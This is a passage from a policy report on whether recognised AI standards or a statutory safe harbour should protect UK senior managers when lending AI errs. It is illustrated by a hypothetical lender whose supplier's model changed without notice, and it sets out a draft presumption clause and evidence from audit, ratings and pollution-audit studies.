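No regulator has said that following any of these documents proves that a senior manager took reasonable steps, and most of the documents rule out that use or something close to it. The FSB's practices do not change legal duties, the American guidance sets no enforceable standard, and the OCC's framework is for examiners. The Adoption Plan expresses only a hope of acceptance, and on the narrower matter of due diligence. SS1/23 comes closest, since the PRA wrote it and also enforces the Duty of Responsibility, but a bank that follows it has met the PRA's expectations on model risk and has no promise about what would happen to a named executive.

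These standards can still serve as evidence. The regulators weigh whether a manager sought independent expert opinion and whether the firm had adequate procedures, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a self-assessment against the Treasury's objectives is relevant to both. How relevant depends on what the manager did with it. A head of lending who read the certificate's scope statement, saw that it left out model updates and set up her own nightly test has used the certificate well. One who only filed it is in roughly the same position as TSB's chief information officer, who relied on a letter from his supplier.

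These documents may do more to weaken a manager's defence than to support it. Once the FSB, MAS and the OCC have all warned in print about suppliers changing models without notice, it is harder to argue that a competent lender could not have foreseen such a change. An executive who ignores the published material therefore takes on some extra risk, but following all of it does not guarantee protection.

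The table compares the documents on four subjects that a report on accountability might cover. "Testable" means the document contains requirements an assessor could check with fairly consistent results. "Partial" means the document addresses the subject but leaves the firm or examiner to decide what is good enough.

| Document | Firm's management system | Controls around one AI system | Outcomes for customers | Steps a named person took |
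|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, with 42006 for its auditors | Testable; outside bodies certify it | Partial | Empty | Empty |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Empty | Partial; impact assessment only | Partial; foresees harm but does not measure it | Empty |
| NIST framework and Treasury version | Partial; the Treasury version adds sample evidence | Partial; the same | Partial; no pass marks | Empty |
| PRA SS1/23 | Partial; banks assess themselves | Partial; independent staff validate each model | Empty | Partial; names a senior manager and lists duties |
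| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Partial | Partial; leaves out generative and agentic AI | Empty | Empty |
| OCC examiner framework | Partial | Partial; the closest match to Tarnbrook's fault | Empty | Empty |
| MAS guidelines | Partial; from October 2027 | Partial; from October 2028 | Empty | Empty |
| EU harmonised standards | Testable, once complete | Testable, once complete | Partial; accuracy and bias in the system | Empty |
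| FSB sound practices | Partial | Partial | Empty | Empty |
| Adoption Plan scheme | Empty | Proposed, for the supplier's part only | Empty | Empty |

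## What would a safe harbour protect, and how could one be written?

No regulator accepts an existing AI standard as proof of reasonable steps, so a head of lending who follows one can only hope that it counts in her favour. A safe harbour would give her compliance a stated legal effect. People use the term for provisions of very different strength, so it helps to ask four questions about any of them:

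- Whom does it protect: the firm, the senior manager or both?
- What does it protect them from? A finding of breach, a penalty and a customer's claim for compensation are separate things. A manager who avoids a fine may still lose her career over a published finding.
- What do they have to do to qualify? They might have to follow a standard, pass an independent test, or find and fix the fault themselves.
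- Who can challenge the protection, and what would the challenger have to prove?

Tarnbrook as it was in March 2026 would have qualified for very little protection, so a better-run version of the firm is a fairer test of a safe harbour. Suppose it met all eight of the sample criteria for its lending AI, and an independent assessor confirmed this in February. The language model still changed without notice on 2 March. The nightly test missed the change because it happened to include nobody whose pay had arrived under a new name. The alarm on "new job" cases went off a week later and the head of lending stopped the system that afternoon, but it had already wrongly refused about a dozen people. The FCA now asks whether she took reasonable steps.

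### Protections that rest on a regulator's word

The weakest form of safe harbour is a set of published examples, such as the FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor AI practice. The FCA has attached no new expectations to them, so the head of lending could show that she had done everything they recommend and still have no guarantee of the outcome.

An enforcer's statement about how it intends to use its powers is hardly stronger. When companies in Colorado asked for more time to comply with the state's new rules on automated decisions, the attorney general's department replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

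An industry code that the FCA recognises has a little more force. In 2019 the FCA recognised the FX Global Code, which central banks and market participants wrote for wholesale currency trading, much of which is unregulated. Under the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, behaviour in line with a recognised code "will tend to indicate compliance" with rules that refer to proper standards of market conduct, and the FCA "will usually not take action" over it. This policy applies only to unregulated activities. Consumer lending is regulated, so an AI code with the same status would not have protected the head of lending.

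The FCA makes a firmer promise to people who follow its own guidance. It "will not take action against a person" for conduct that it considers to have followed the guidance in force at the time. The promise also covers other materials it publishes to support its Handbook, and industry guidance it has formally confirmed. Under the FCA's *EG 2.10 Industry guidance*, a section of its former enforcement guide, confirmed guidance was voluntary and there were other ways to comply.

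"A person" includes a senior manager, and the FCA applies the same approach to cases under the Duty of Responsibility. If the FCA had published guidance telling lenders to count refusals by reason, set an alarm and practise stopping the system, the head of lending with the better controls would have been fairly safe. She would still have faced some risk, because the FCA itself decides whether she followed the guidance, and vaguer guidance gives it more room to decide that she did not.

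The wording of this promise also leaves it unclear whether the October examples count as materials in support of the Handbook. If they do, someone who copied the good practice may be protected after all. The statement that the examples create no new expectations does not settle the question, which the FCA could resolve in one sentence.

The FCA has already written roughly this kind of guidance on other subjects. Its guidance on non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, took effect on 1 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA issues final guidance on non-financial misconduct*, it includes reasonable steps that managers might take and was meant to reduce their risk when misconduct happens in the areas they oversee. Senior managers are still at risk if they should reasonably have known about the misconduct and had the authority to prevent it.

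Another useful model is the guidance on Prescribed Responsibilities that the FCA issued in April 2026. For each responsibility, it lists the senior managers most likely to be appropriate holders and the choices the FCA would generally consider harder to justify. Guidance on AI could similarly list which checks by a manager are likely to be appropriate and which are harder to justify. For example, relying on a supplier's tests might be acceptable for a tool that sorts complaints but hard to justify for one that refuses loans.

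### Protections that a court or tribunal has to weigh

UK money-laundering law goes further by placing a duty on the courts. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it is an offence for someone in a regulated business to fail to report suspected money laundering. In deciding whether a person is guilty, the court "must consider whether he followed any relevant guidance" that the Treasury had approved. For financial firms, this guidance comes from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body of trade associations. The FCA also takes the guidance into account when deciding whether to fine a firm for poor money-laundering controls.

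This protection covers individuals as well as firms. The court must consider the guidance, but Parliament did not specify how much weight it should carry. Under a similar provision for AI, the head of lending could have insisted that the Upper Tribunal consider her compliance with an approved standard. But the Tribunal would probably have done so anyway, since the reasonable-steps test covers all the circumstances.

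An evidential provision does give some indication of weight. Section 138C of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a regulator make a rule whose breach has no consequences of its own, but the regulator must link it to another of its rules. It can provide that breaking the first rule tends to show a breach of the second, that compliance with the first "may be relied on as tending to establish compliance" with the second, or both.

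If the FCA had made an evidential rule about testing and monitoring lending models and linked it to the Consumer Duty, better-run Tarnbrook could have relied on its compliance with that rule as evidence that it had met the duty. The FCA could still have argued that other facts outweighed that evidence, because "tending to establish" is weaker than "establishing". Section 138C allows an evidential rule to be linked only to another rule made by the same regulator. The Duty of Responsibility is in the Act itself, so the FCA cannot attach an evidential rule to it.

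The regulators, however, make the senior manager conduct rules themselves. As section 138C is worded, the FCA could provide that following a stated set of steps over AI counts as tending to show compliance with its conduct rule on reasonable steps. The PRA could do the same for its own version, the rule under which it fined TSB's chief information officer. I think this is the strongest protection for a senior manager that either regulator could create without Parliament.

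### Presumptions and defences

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that meet a harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements for such systems, as far as the standard covers them. The European standards bodies have not yet finished the standards, so lenders cannot rely on this presumption for credit scoring. National authorities will be able to rebut the presumption, including by showing that the standard itself falls short.

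The presumption would mostly help the company that supplies the AI, because it covers only the section of the Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the duties of businesses that use those systems are in another section. If the Act applied to Tarnbrook, the firm could have bought a scoring system presumed to conform, but would still have had to prove that its own staff oversaw the system properly. The head of lending would have gained some evidence that she had chosen a sound supplier.

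Two American states have gone further and written defences into their AI laws. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, the courts start from a rebuttable presumption that the defendant "used reasonable care". A defendant also "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of several ways:

- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred;
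- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail;
- following a state agency's guidelines;
- an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

Companies therefore need to follow a framework only if they rely on internal review. The Texas defence does not require the defendant to find the violation quickly or, on its wording, to fix it. Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time. Each violation that a company cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

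Even the real Tarnbrook might have had this defence, because it learned of its fault from Mr Pryce's complaint six months later. But it would not have needed one, because the Texas law bans only certain uses of AI, and misreading a payroll name is not one of them. The law does ban intentional discrimination against a group that civil rights law protects, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. The defence is generous, but it applies to a narrow duty, and a British head of lending is accountable for much more.

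### What became of Colorado's defence

Colorado's 2024 law came closest to a safe harbour built on AI standards. The law, which the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed that May, gave a company a defence if the company could prove two things. It had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it complied with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent recognised framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

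The better-run Tarnbrook would have met the first condition, because its own alarm exposed the fault and the firm stopped the system the same day. The second would have been harder to meet, because nobody certifies compliance with NIST's framework, so the firm would have had to argue that it complied.

Colorado's defence never took effect, because the governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old one was due to start. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, reflected in federal efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. According to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the new law drops the old one's presumption, defences and exemption for small companies (FPF (2026)).

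The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It requires companies to notify consumers, keep records, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. AI developers must tell the companies that use their systems about material updates, a duty that might have alerted Tarnbrook's supplier in March. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but can skip this for knowing or repeated violations. The 60-day requirement ends in 2030.

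The details are still unsettled. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, so enforcement may begin after the law takes effect. The law firm advises companies to keep any testing programmes they built to qualify for the old defence because they are good governance, though they no longer earn that defence.

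### How the two states treat banks

Both states treated banks separately, on the theory that bank supervisors already oversee the same issues. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a bank was in full compliance if supervisors examined it under published guidance on high-risk AI that was at least as strict as the law. The guidance also had to require banks to audit regularly for discrimination and act to reduce it. Few banks could probably have met these conditions by 2026, because the new federal guidance on models is not binding and excludes generative AI.

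The 2026 law has no general exemption for banks, although insurers that are subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders get what Cooley's *The new Colorado AI Act* calls a "limited disclosure safe harbor". A lender that sends a refused applicant the notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one, provided the federal notice also contains what the Colorado law requires. The safe harbour doesn't relieve the lender of any other duty.

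In Texas, a federally insured bank counts as complying with the ban on discriminatory AI if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations". On a literal reading, a bank could lose this protection through a breach unrelated to AI. A lender like Tarnbrook, which takes no deposits, would not qualify.

A UK safe harbour could copy the idea of accepting another supervisor's work, but this is difficult because, as the Colorado and Texas conditions show, the accepted regime has to cover the same risk. For example, a UK bank's compliance with the PRA's model risk principles is some evidence that it controls its models, but very little evidence that it treats refused customers fairly.

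### What the regulators could do alone

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) explains that the Senior Managers Regime is set out in the 2000 Act and carried out through the regulators' rules. Who could create each kind of protection therefore depends on whether it would change the Act or the rules.

| Form | Who could make it in the UK | What it could cover for a senior manager |
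|---|---|---|
| Published examples | FCA or PRA | Nothing certain |
| Recognised industry code | An industry body, with FCA recognition | Unregulated activities only, unless the FCA widens its policy |
| Guidance, with a policy of not acting against those who follow it | FCA or PRA | The Duty of Responsibility and the conduct rules |
| Evidential provision | FCA or PRA, by rule | The conduct rules only |
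| Guidance that a court or tribunal must consider | Parliament | Whatever the Act specifies |
| Presumption or defence | Parliament | Whatever the Act specifies |

Guidance could be ready soonest and would cover both routes to a penalty, but it is the regulator's own policy, which it can change for future conduct. An evidential rule has legal force but cannot cover the Duty of Responsibility. Ministers would need an Act to bind the Tribunal on both routes. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which is before the Commons, already amends the regime, so it would be the natural place for a clause.

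A bank would need both regulators to act, because the FCA's policy does not commit the PRA. Tarnbrook deals only with the FCA.

### Why protecting the firm does not protect the manager

Suppose Parliament provided that a firm whose AI met a recognised standard would not be fined for the system's mistakes. The firm would still have committed a breach, so the FCA could penalise the manager responsible for lending if she had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

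A stronger provision would treat the firm as having committed no breach. This would block a case under the Duty of Responsibility, which requires a breach by the firm. But the FCA can also act against a manager for breaking a conduct rule, even without a case against the firm. If an assessor had passed all Tarnbrook's controls and the head of lending had then ignored three emails about them, the firm's certificate would be a weak defence of her conduct.

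The conduct rules are also where enforcement has happened. By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of its conduct code. These had led to eight fines on individuals, and 22 were still running. The code also covers junior staff, so not all of these cases are against senior managers. Mondaq counts no cases under the Duty of Responsibility, so a safe harbour limited to that duty would protect managers from the less used of the two powers.

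A senior manager does have some protection, because an earlier finding against the firm does not bind her in a Duty of Responsibility case if she was not a party to it. If Tarnbrook settled and admitted a breach to save money, its head of lending could still argue that there had been no breach.

### Who else could act against Tarnbrook

A promise by the FCA limits only what the FCA does. The American laws have the same limit. Colorado's 2024 defence applied only to actions brought by the attorney general, and compliance with the state's 2026 law "does not constitute a defense" to a breach of any other law. In the UK, Mr Pryce, or someone refused alongside him, would have at least three other routes.

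He could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Under the 2000 Act, the ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case. The ombudsman takes account of the FCA's rules, guidance and good industry practice, so meeting a recognised standard would help Tarnbrook's argument. But an ombudsman could easily find that the firm was careful in general and still treated Mr Pryce unfairly, because he had not changed jobs. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that the ombudsman should have to treat a firm as having acted fairly if it had complied with the relevant FCA rules. This change would help a firm that had followed a voluntary standard only if the FCA had tied that standard to its rules.

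The ICO could ask whether Tarnbrook had told Mr Pryce that the decision was automated and let him contest it. Its powers come from data-protection law, which the FCA cannot alter by rule or guidance. The UK GDPR gives firms limited protection, because the ICO must consider their adherence to approved codes of conduct or certification schemes when deciding on a fine. An FCA standard would count in that decision only if the ICO approved it too.

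The third route is a discrimination claim. Suppose the language model had also misread the pay of women returning from maternity leave, whose wages may restart under a different reference. One of them could sue Tarnbrook in the county court under the Equality Act 2010. If she showed that the system put women at a particular disadvantage, Tarnbrook would have to justify the system as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The court might accept an assessor's report as evidence on that point, but neither the report nor the FCA's decision not to act would bind it. Parliament could write a safe harbour that also blocked these claims, but that would take rights away from refused applicants, who would have had no say in the assessment.

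### A sketch of a clause

The clause below would protect only the senior manager, and only against the financial regulators. It is a plain-English sketch, and a parliamentary drafter would need to add many more definitions.

1. In a case about an AI system, the regulator and the Upper Tribunal must presume that a senior manager took reasonable steps if the manager proves the conditions in paragraph 2. This applies to the Duty of Responsibility and to any conduct rule that depends on reasonable steps.
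2. The conditions are that:
   - in the 12 months before the breach, an independent assessor had reported that the firm's controls over the system met a recognised standard;
   - the report covered the use of the system that led to the breach;
   - the system had not changed since the assessment, or had changed without the manager's knowledge and despite the checks that the standard requires;
   - the manager had read the report, dealt with every exception in it, and recorded a decision on each warning within the time the standard allows.
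3. The regulator may rebut the presumption by proving that facts the manager knew, or should have known, called for a further step that the manager did not take.
4. The presumption does not protect a manager who misled the assessor, or who let a breach continue after learning of it.
5. This clause does not affect the firm's liability, a customer's right to redress, the powers of any other regulator, or any claim under equality or data-protection law.
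6. A recognised standard is one that the regulator names in its rules. If the regulator withdraws recognition, the withdrawal affects only later conduct.

The rebuttal in paragraph 3 matters because the FCA already has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. A clause that merely presumed she had taken them would leave her roughly where she is now. The Texas presumption of reasonable care has this weakness wherever the attorney general would have had to prove carelessness anyway. Under the sketch, the FCA would have to identify something in her own situation that should have made her realise the standard was not enough. It could not just argue that a competent manager would have run more tests than the standard requires.

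The sketch includes a condition about changes to the system because a report on an AI system should lapse when the system changes. Applied strictly, that rule would end the manager's protection as soon as a developer updated the model without telling anyone, which is when she would most need it. The sketch therefore continues the protection until the firm's checks reveal the change or she learns of it some other way. A manager who had skipped the checks could not rely on this extension.

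The clause would not have protected the real head of lending. She had no assessor's report, so the FCA would have had to prove its case in the ordinary way. Her counterpart at the better-run firm would have benefited from the presumption, because her report was a month old and covered the loans in question, the change was unannounced, and she stopped the system on the day the alarm went off. To rebut the presumption, the FCA would have had to find an earlier warning sign she had missed.

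Suppose, though, that somebody had emailed her on 4 March to say that three applicants with supposedly new jobs had held the same jobs for years, and she had waited for the alarm. Three cases would not prove a fault, and the standard allows her five working days to record a decision. A tribunal might still find that telephoning a few more applicants was an obvious further step. She would lose the presumption, and the dispute would be about how a competent manager would have responded to one email, much as it would be under the present law.

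## Would a recognised standard or safe harbour strengthen accountability or weaken it?

The clause sketched above would have helped the head of lending at the better-run Tarnbrook, but no major UK body has formally asked for anything like it. Regulators, trade bodies and the government's advisers have instead asked for clearer guidance, shared checks on suppliers or more tolerance of mistakes. Most want to keep the Senior Managers Regime as it is.

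### Who wants what

The FCA refuses to write rules specifically for AI. In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said this was because the technology changes "every three to six months". *AI regulation in financial services*, an article by the law firm BCLP, reports that he promised to intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (Starling Insights, 2025) reports that he also said the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". In June 2026 Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy, repeated that no new AI regulations were coming.

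This may comfort managers, but it does not bind the FCA. Rathi's refusal to write AI rules is also narrower than it sounds. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech on how it regulates, the FCA accepted that some areas will still need detailed rules. A standard that the industry wrote and the FCA only recognised would not be an FCA rule on AI.

Mills wants the FCA to clarify what reasonable steps require, and thinks this could give firms more confidence to adopt delegated and autonomous AI. He also wants the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test their systems, to build its own ability to assess models "without becoming a certification function". The FCA has since said that systems in which AI acts on its own need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers. It has not said who should provide that assurance or against what criteria.

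The government's two AI Champions for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, proposed the shared supplier certificates. The government accepted the recommendations addressed to it when Rees and Dhawan (2026) published their *AI Adoption Plan*, but the industry is responsible for the certificate scheme. The Champions will stay in post until the end of July 2027 to continue the work, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt extends appointment of Financial Services AI Champions*.

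TheCityUK came closest to asking for protection. Its members want supervisors to tolerate "inevitable error" and to judge a firm on its overall balance of risk and benefit, its governance and how it puts things right. This request concerns the FCA's attitude, not the law. The members disagree about written guidance, because some fear that even non-binding examples would come to be treated as rules. TheCityUK leans towards voluntary, industry-led schemes for labels that tell customers which AI tools to trust.

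The strongest call for a recognised standard comes from Zango, a company that sells compliance software and would find it easier to sell if there were a standard. *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* (Whalen, 2026) describes Zango's report, for which the company interviewed 27 senior leaders at UK and European financial institutions and held four roundtables with 60 more practitioners. Zango wants guidance modelled on the industry's money-laundering guidance, which the Treasury approves and which courts must consider.

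Other supporters have similar interests. techUK, which represents technology companies, says the Champions' scheme would give suppliers "a clear route to market credibility". In *Building trust in AI*, PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance, says it expects firms to have to test and monitor their models more rigorously. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British AI assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024 and could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. The supporters may still be right, but their forecasts of demand are weak evidence of need.

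In April 2026 Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts for Mills and asked what would make them more willing to use AI for their finances. The most popular answers were clear protections if something goes wrong (32%) and evidence of accuracy and reliability (30%). The questions were mainly about tools customers would use themselves, so the answers are an indirect guide to their views on a lender's AI. Still, a good assurance standard could supply the evidence, while a safe harbour for managers would not protect customers. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on customers' interests, campaigned for the duty of care that became the Consumer Duty, so it is unlikely to welcome such an exception for managers.

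### Does fear of liability hold firms back?

The case for recognising a standard rests on three claims, each of which depends on the one before: that unclear liability stops managers from using AI that would help customers, that a known standard would remove much of that uncertainty, and that firms would then spend their money on the right controls.

By many accounts, managers are uncertain about what is expected of them. The Treasury Committee asked for guidance on the assurance expected of senior managers and said the current approach gives firms "little practical clarity" (The Independent, *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*). Lawyers urged the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings (Davidson, 2026, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*). After the FCA published its examples in October, David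 Rundle (2026), a partner at BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The adoption figures suggest that this uncertainty has not stopped many firms from adopting AI. The Paypers reports that 86% of firms in the regulators' 2026 survey use AI. The Adoption Plan puts the figure from their 2024 survey at around 75%, and the Duty of Responsibility did not change in between. The leaders Zango interviewed complained that business teams were deploying AI much faster than risk and compliance staff could oversee it, and several institutions could not identify all the AI tools they had.

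A firm counts as an AI user in adoption figures even if its staff only use AI to summarise meetings. Fear of personal liability would show up in riskier decisions, such as whether to let a system refuse loans or settle claims on its own, which the overall figures don't measure. The figures also depend on which firms respond. A government survey in early 2025 put AI use across finance and property at 21%, and found that large firms in the economy as a whole were more than twice as likely to use AI as small ones.

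A better test would compare managers who face different amounts of liability for the same work. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) does this for bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who could lose their own wealth if their banks failed. New marital property laws shielded some family wealth from creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Compared with banks whose managers had married earlier, those with better-protected managers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The study found no sign that limiting liability increased investment in the surrounding counties.

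Those bankers were risking their homes, and new technology had little to do with their choices, so the result applies only loosely to AI. It still counts against the idea that personally liable managers turn down good opportunities along with bad ones. Personal liability probably delays the most autonomous uses of AI in finance, but nobody has shown how many of those uses would have helped customers.

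### Would a standard reduce the uncertainty?

The effect depends on how specific the standard is. If it required Tarnbrook to carry out "appropriate monitoring", the head of lending would be no better off than she is with the FCA's current list of factors. If it required reviewers to catch 80 of 100 planted errors, she would know by the end of the test whether she had met it.

A specific standard gives managers certainty by taking away some of their freedom, so firms that ask for both clarity and flexibility are asking for things that partly conflict. The division among TheCityUK's members illustrates this. Some worry that examples will turn into rules, which assumes that firms would follow them closely, as supporters of a standard hope they will.

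The regulator's response has to be certain too. A lender could meet every criterion and still worry if the FCA had said only that it "may" take the result into account. The Adoption Plan uses "may" in this way about supplier certificates.

### Would firms then invest in the right controls?

The best evidence comes from studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirements on financial controls.

At first, the controls requirement applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared otherwise similar companies just above and just below that threshold. Those above it reported their earnings more cautiously, but their audit fees roughly doubled, and on balance the requirement reduced the market value of small companies.

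Later work was more favourable to the audits. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), by Ge, Koester and McVay, estimated that small companies exempt from the outside auditor's opinion saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because some of them left weak controls unrepaired. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on a statistical model of which companies had weak controls they did not disclose.

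An auditor can prove that a total is wrong because accounting has settled rules about what a correct figure is. AI lending has no such rules, so two underwriters may disagree about a refusal. The drawbacks of audit standards probably carry over to AI lending more than the benefits do, at least until a standard for it has reliable criteria.

Sarbanes-Oxley also gives executives no protection in return for a clean audit, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Any improvement from the audits came from examination alone. These studies therefore support a recognised assurance standard but provide no evidence for a safe harbour.

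### A standard for technology that will not stand still

Rathi's objection to AI rules, that the technology changes too quickly, applies to any written standard. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025, when he began his review, and July 2026. The government decided against certifying assessors' methods partly because of this pace, and its roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. At the pace Rathi describes, AI would have changed between one and four times while a firm waited.

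Some requirements become outdated much more slowly than others. A rule that at most 5% of refusals may be wrong would have made sense for human underwriters in 1995, and will still make sense for whatever system reads bank statements in 2035. A rule about how to store prompts may be obsolete in three years. A standard based on results can stay the same while the system changes, provided the firm repeats the tests after each change.

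Even results-based criteria can become irrelevant. If Tarnbrook replaced its reviewers with the AI, the test of those reviewers would be useless, and people might not notice that the standard no longer tested the main safeguard. TheCityUK points to Singapore's "living frameworks", which the country's regulator updates regularly. A stricter version would end recognition on a fixed date unless the FCA renewed it, so that an old standard could not stay recognised just because nobody had reviewed it.

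### When a certificate replaces judgement

Critics of recognition can point to credit ratings. From the 1970s, US regulators used approved agencies' ratings to set requirements such as how much capital a broker had to hold against a bond. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission added a Canadian agency, Dominion, to the approved list. Kisgen and Strahan found in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) that, after this approval, a company's borrowing costs fell by about 0.4 percentage points for each notch by which Dominion rated it above the other agencies.

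Dominion had published its ratings before it joined the list, so investors learned nothing new about these companies when it joined. Recognition alone made a favourable rating worth money. Companies then have a reason to look for the most generous assessor, and investors whose rules refer to the rating have less reason to check it. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove reliance on ratings from their rules.

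Relying on one control can also distract from others. Many US states excuse a company from telling customers about a data breach if it had encrypted the data, which is in effect a safe harbour for using encryption. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Miller and Tucker found that American hospitals that adopted encryption did not publicly report fewer data losses. These hospitals reported more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment, which encryption does little to prevent when staff hold the passwords. Miller and Tucker could not rule out every other explanation, but the pattern matches the problem at Tarnbrook, where the checks covered the scoring but the error came from the reading.

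The closest precedent is a group of US state laws on cybersecurity. Since 2018, an Ohio business whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has had a defence to certain lawsuits after a data breach. Connecticut's 2021 law only blocks punitive damages. Good evidence on whether companies improved their security as a result is hard to find. Even a clear result from comparing Ohio with its neighbours would be difficult to interpret, because companies have customers in many states and one state's defence may change little.

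Supporters of a safe harbour can answer that a bond investor had no duty to read the agency's analysis, whereas the clause sketched earlier protects managers only if they exercise their own judgement. This is a good answer to the concern about managers, but it does not stop firms from seeking out a lenient assessor.

### Who writes the standard, and who pays the assessor

Large firms are already prominent in this debate. Both AI Champions work for banks, and contributors to Zango's report include senior people at Santander, Standard Chartered, Lloyds and Revolut. If such firms wrote the standard, they could set requirements that suit their own model-testing departments but that a lender with 20 staff could not meet. They could also choose lenient pass marks. A regulator that recognised the standard would then be endorsing the firms' own view of how careful they should be.

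Small firms already find the regulatory pathways difficult to navigate, according to techUK. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret "reasonable steps", while a small lender has to guess. A published standard would at least give both the same text. The practical remedy is to let firms draft the tests, since they know the work, but not set their own pass marks.

Paying the assessor is harder to get right, and there is experimental evidence on it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on a random half of 473 factories. Each of these factories was assigned an auditor at random instead of choosing its own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of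 their measurements.

When factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors who were assigned to factories and paid from a common fund were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution. Testing smoke is simpler than testing a lending model, and British audit firms have more to lose from scandal than Gujarat's auditors did. But UK lenders would also choose and pay their assessors. If the FCA recognised a standard, it could easily apply the same remedy by requiring lenders to pay into a fund and accept the assessor assigned to them.

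The supply of good assessors is another limit. The government noted in its 2025 roadmap that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued the existing certifications in AI assurance skills. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Accreditation would give assurance firms a mark of credibility, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, but the technical standards behind it are still few and narrow. ICAEW is a professional body for accountants, many of whom would do the assurance work.

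### What customers could lose

A safe harbour that covered the firm's liability would move losses onto customers. The dozen people whom the better-run Tarnbrook wrongly refused would have had a weaker claim because the firm was careful, and few rejected loan applicants would think that reasonable.

A safe harbour that protects only the manager leaves customers' claims against the firm untouched, but it can harm customers indirectly if managers aim only to meet the standard. Suppose a careful lender refuses 1,500 people a month and gets 2% of the refusals wrong, or 30 people, while the standard allows 5%. If the manager no longer gains anything by staying below the limit, and the checks cost money, errors may rise towards 75 a month. That would add up to 540 wrongly refused people a year without the lender failing the standard.

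Supporters can reply that many lenders may now be doing worse than 5% without knowing it, and that a standard would make them find out. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how firms perform now. Before recognising a standard, the FCA could measure this by having a sample of lenders rework randomly chosen refusals. If most were already well below the proposed limit, the limit would be too generous.

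### Partial protection

Between full protection and none lie several narrower options, and they solve different problems.

A rebuttable presumption, like the one sketched earlier, still requires the manager to use her own judgement. But she can never be sure of protection, so it helps cautious managers less than they would like. An expiry date limits the damage from an outdated standard, but it would be unfair for protection to lapse while a manager is relying on it. The FCA could avoid this by announcing the date well in advance.

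Protection could instead cover only uses where a person makes the decision. However, Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime already works effectively for those uses, so managers need the least help there. A lender would also have a reason to call its reviewers decision-makers whatever they did in practice, so the limit would have to depend on how often reviewers catch errors.

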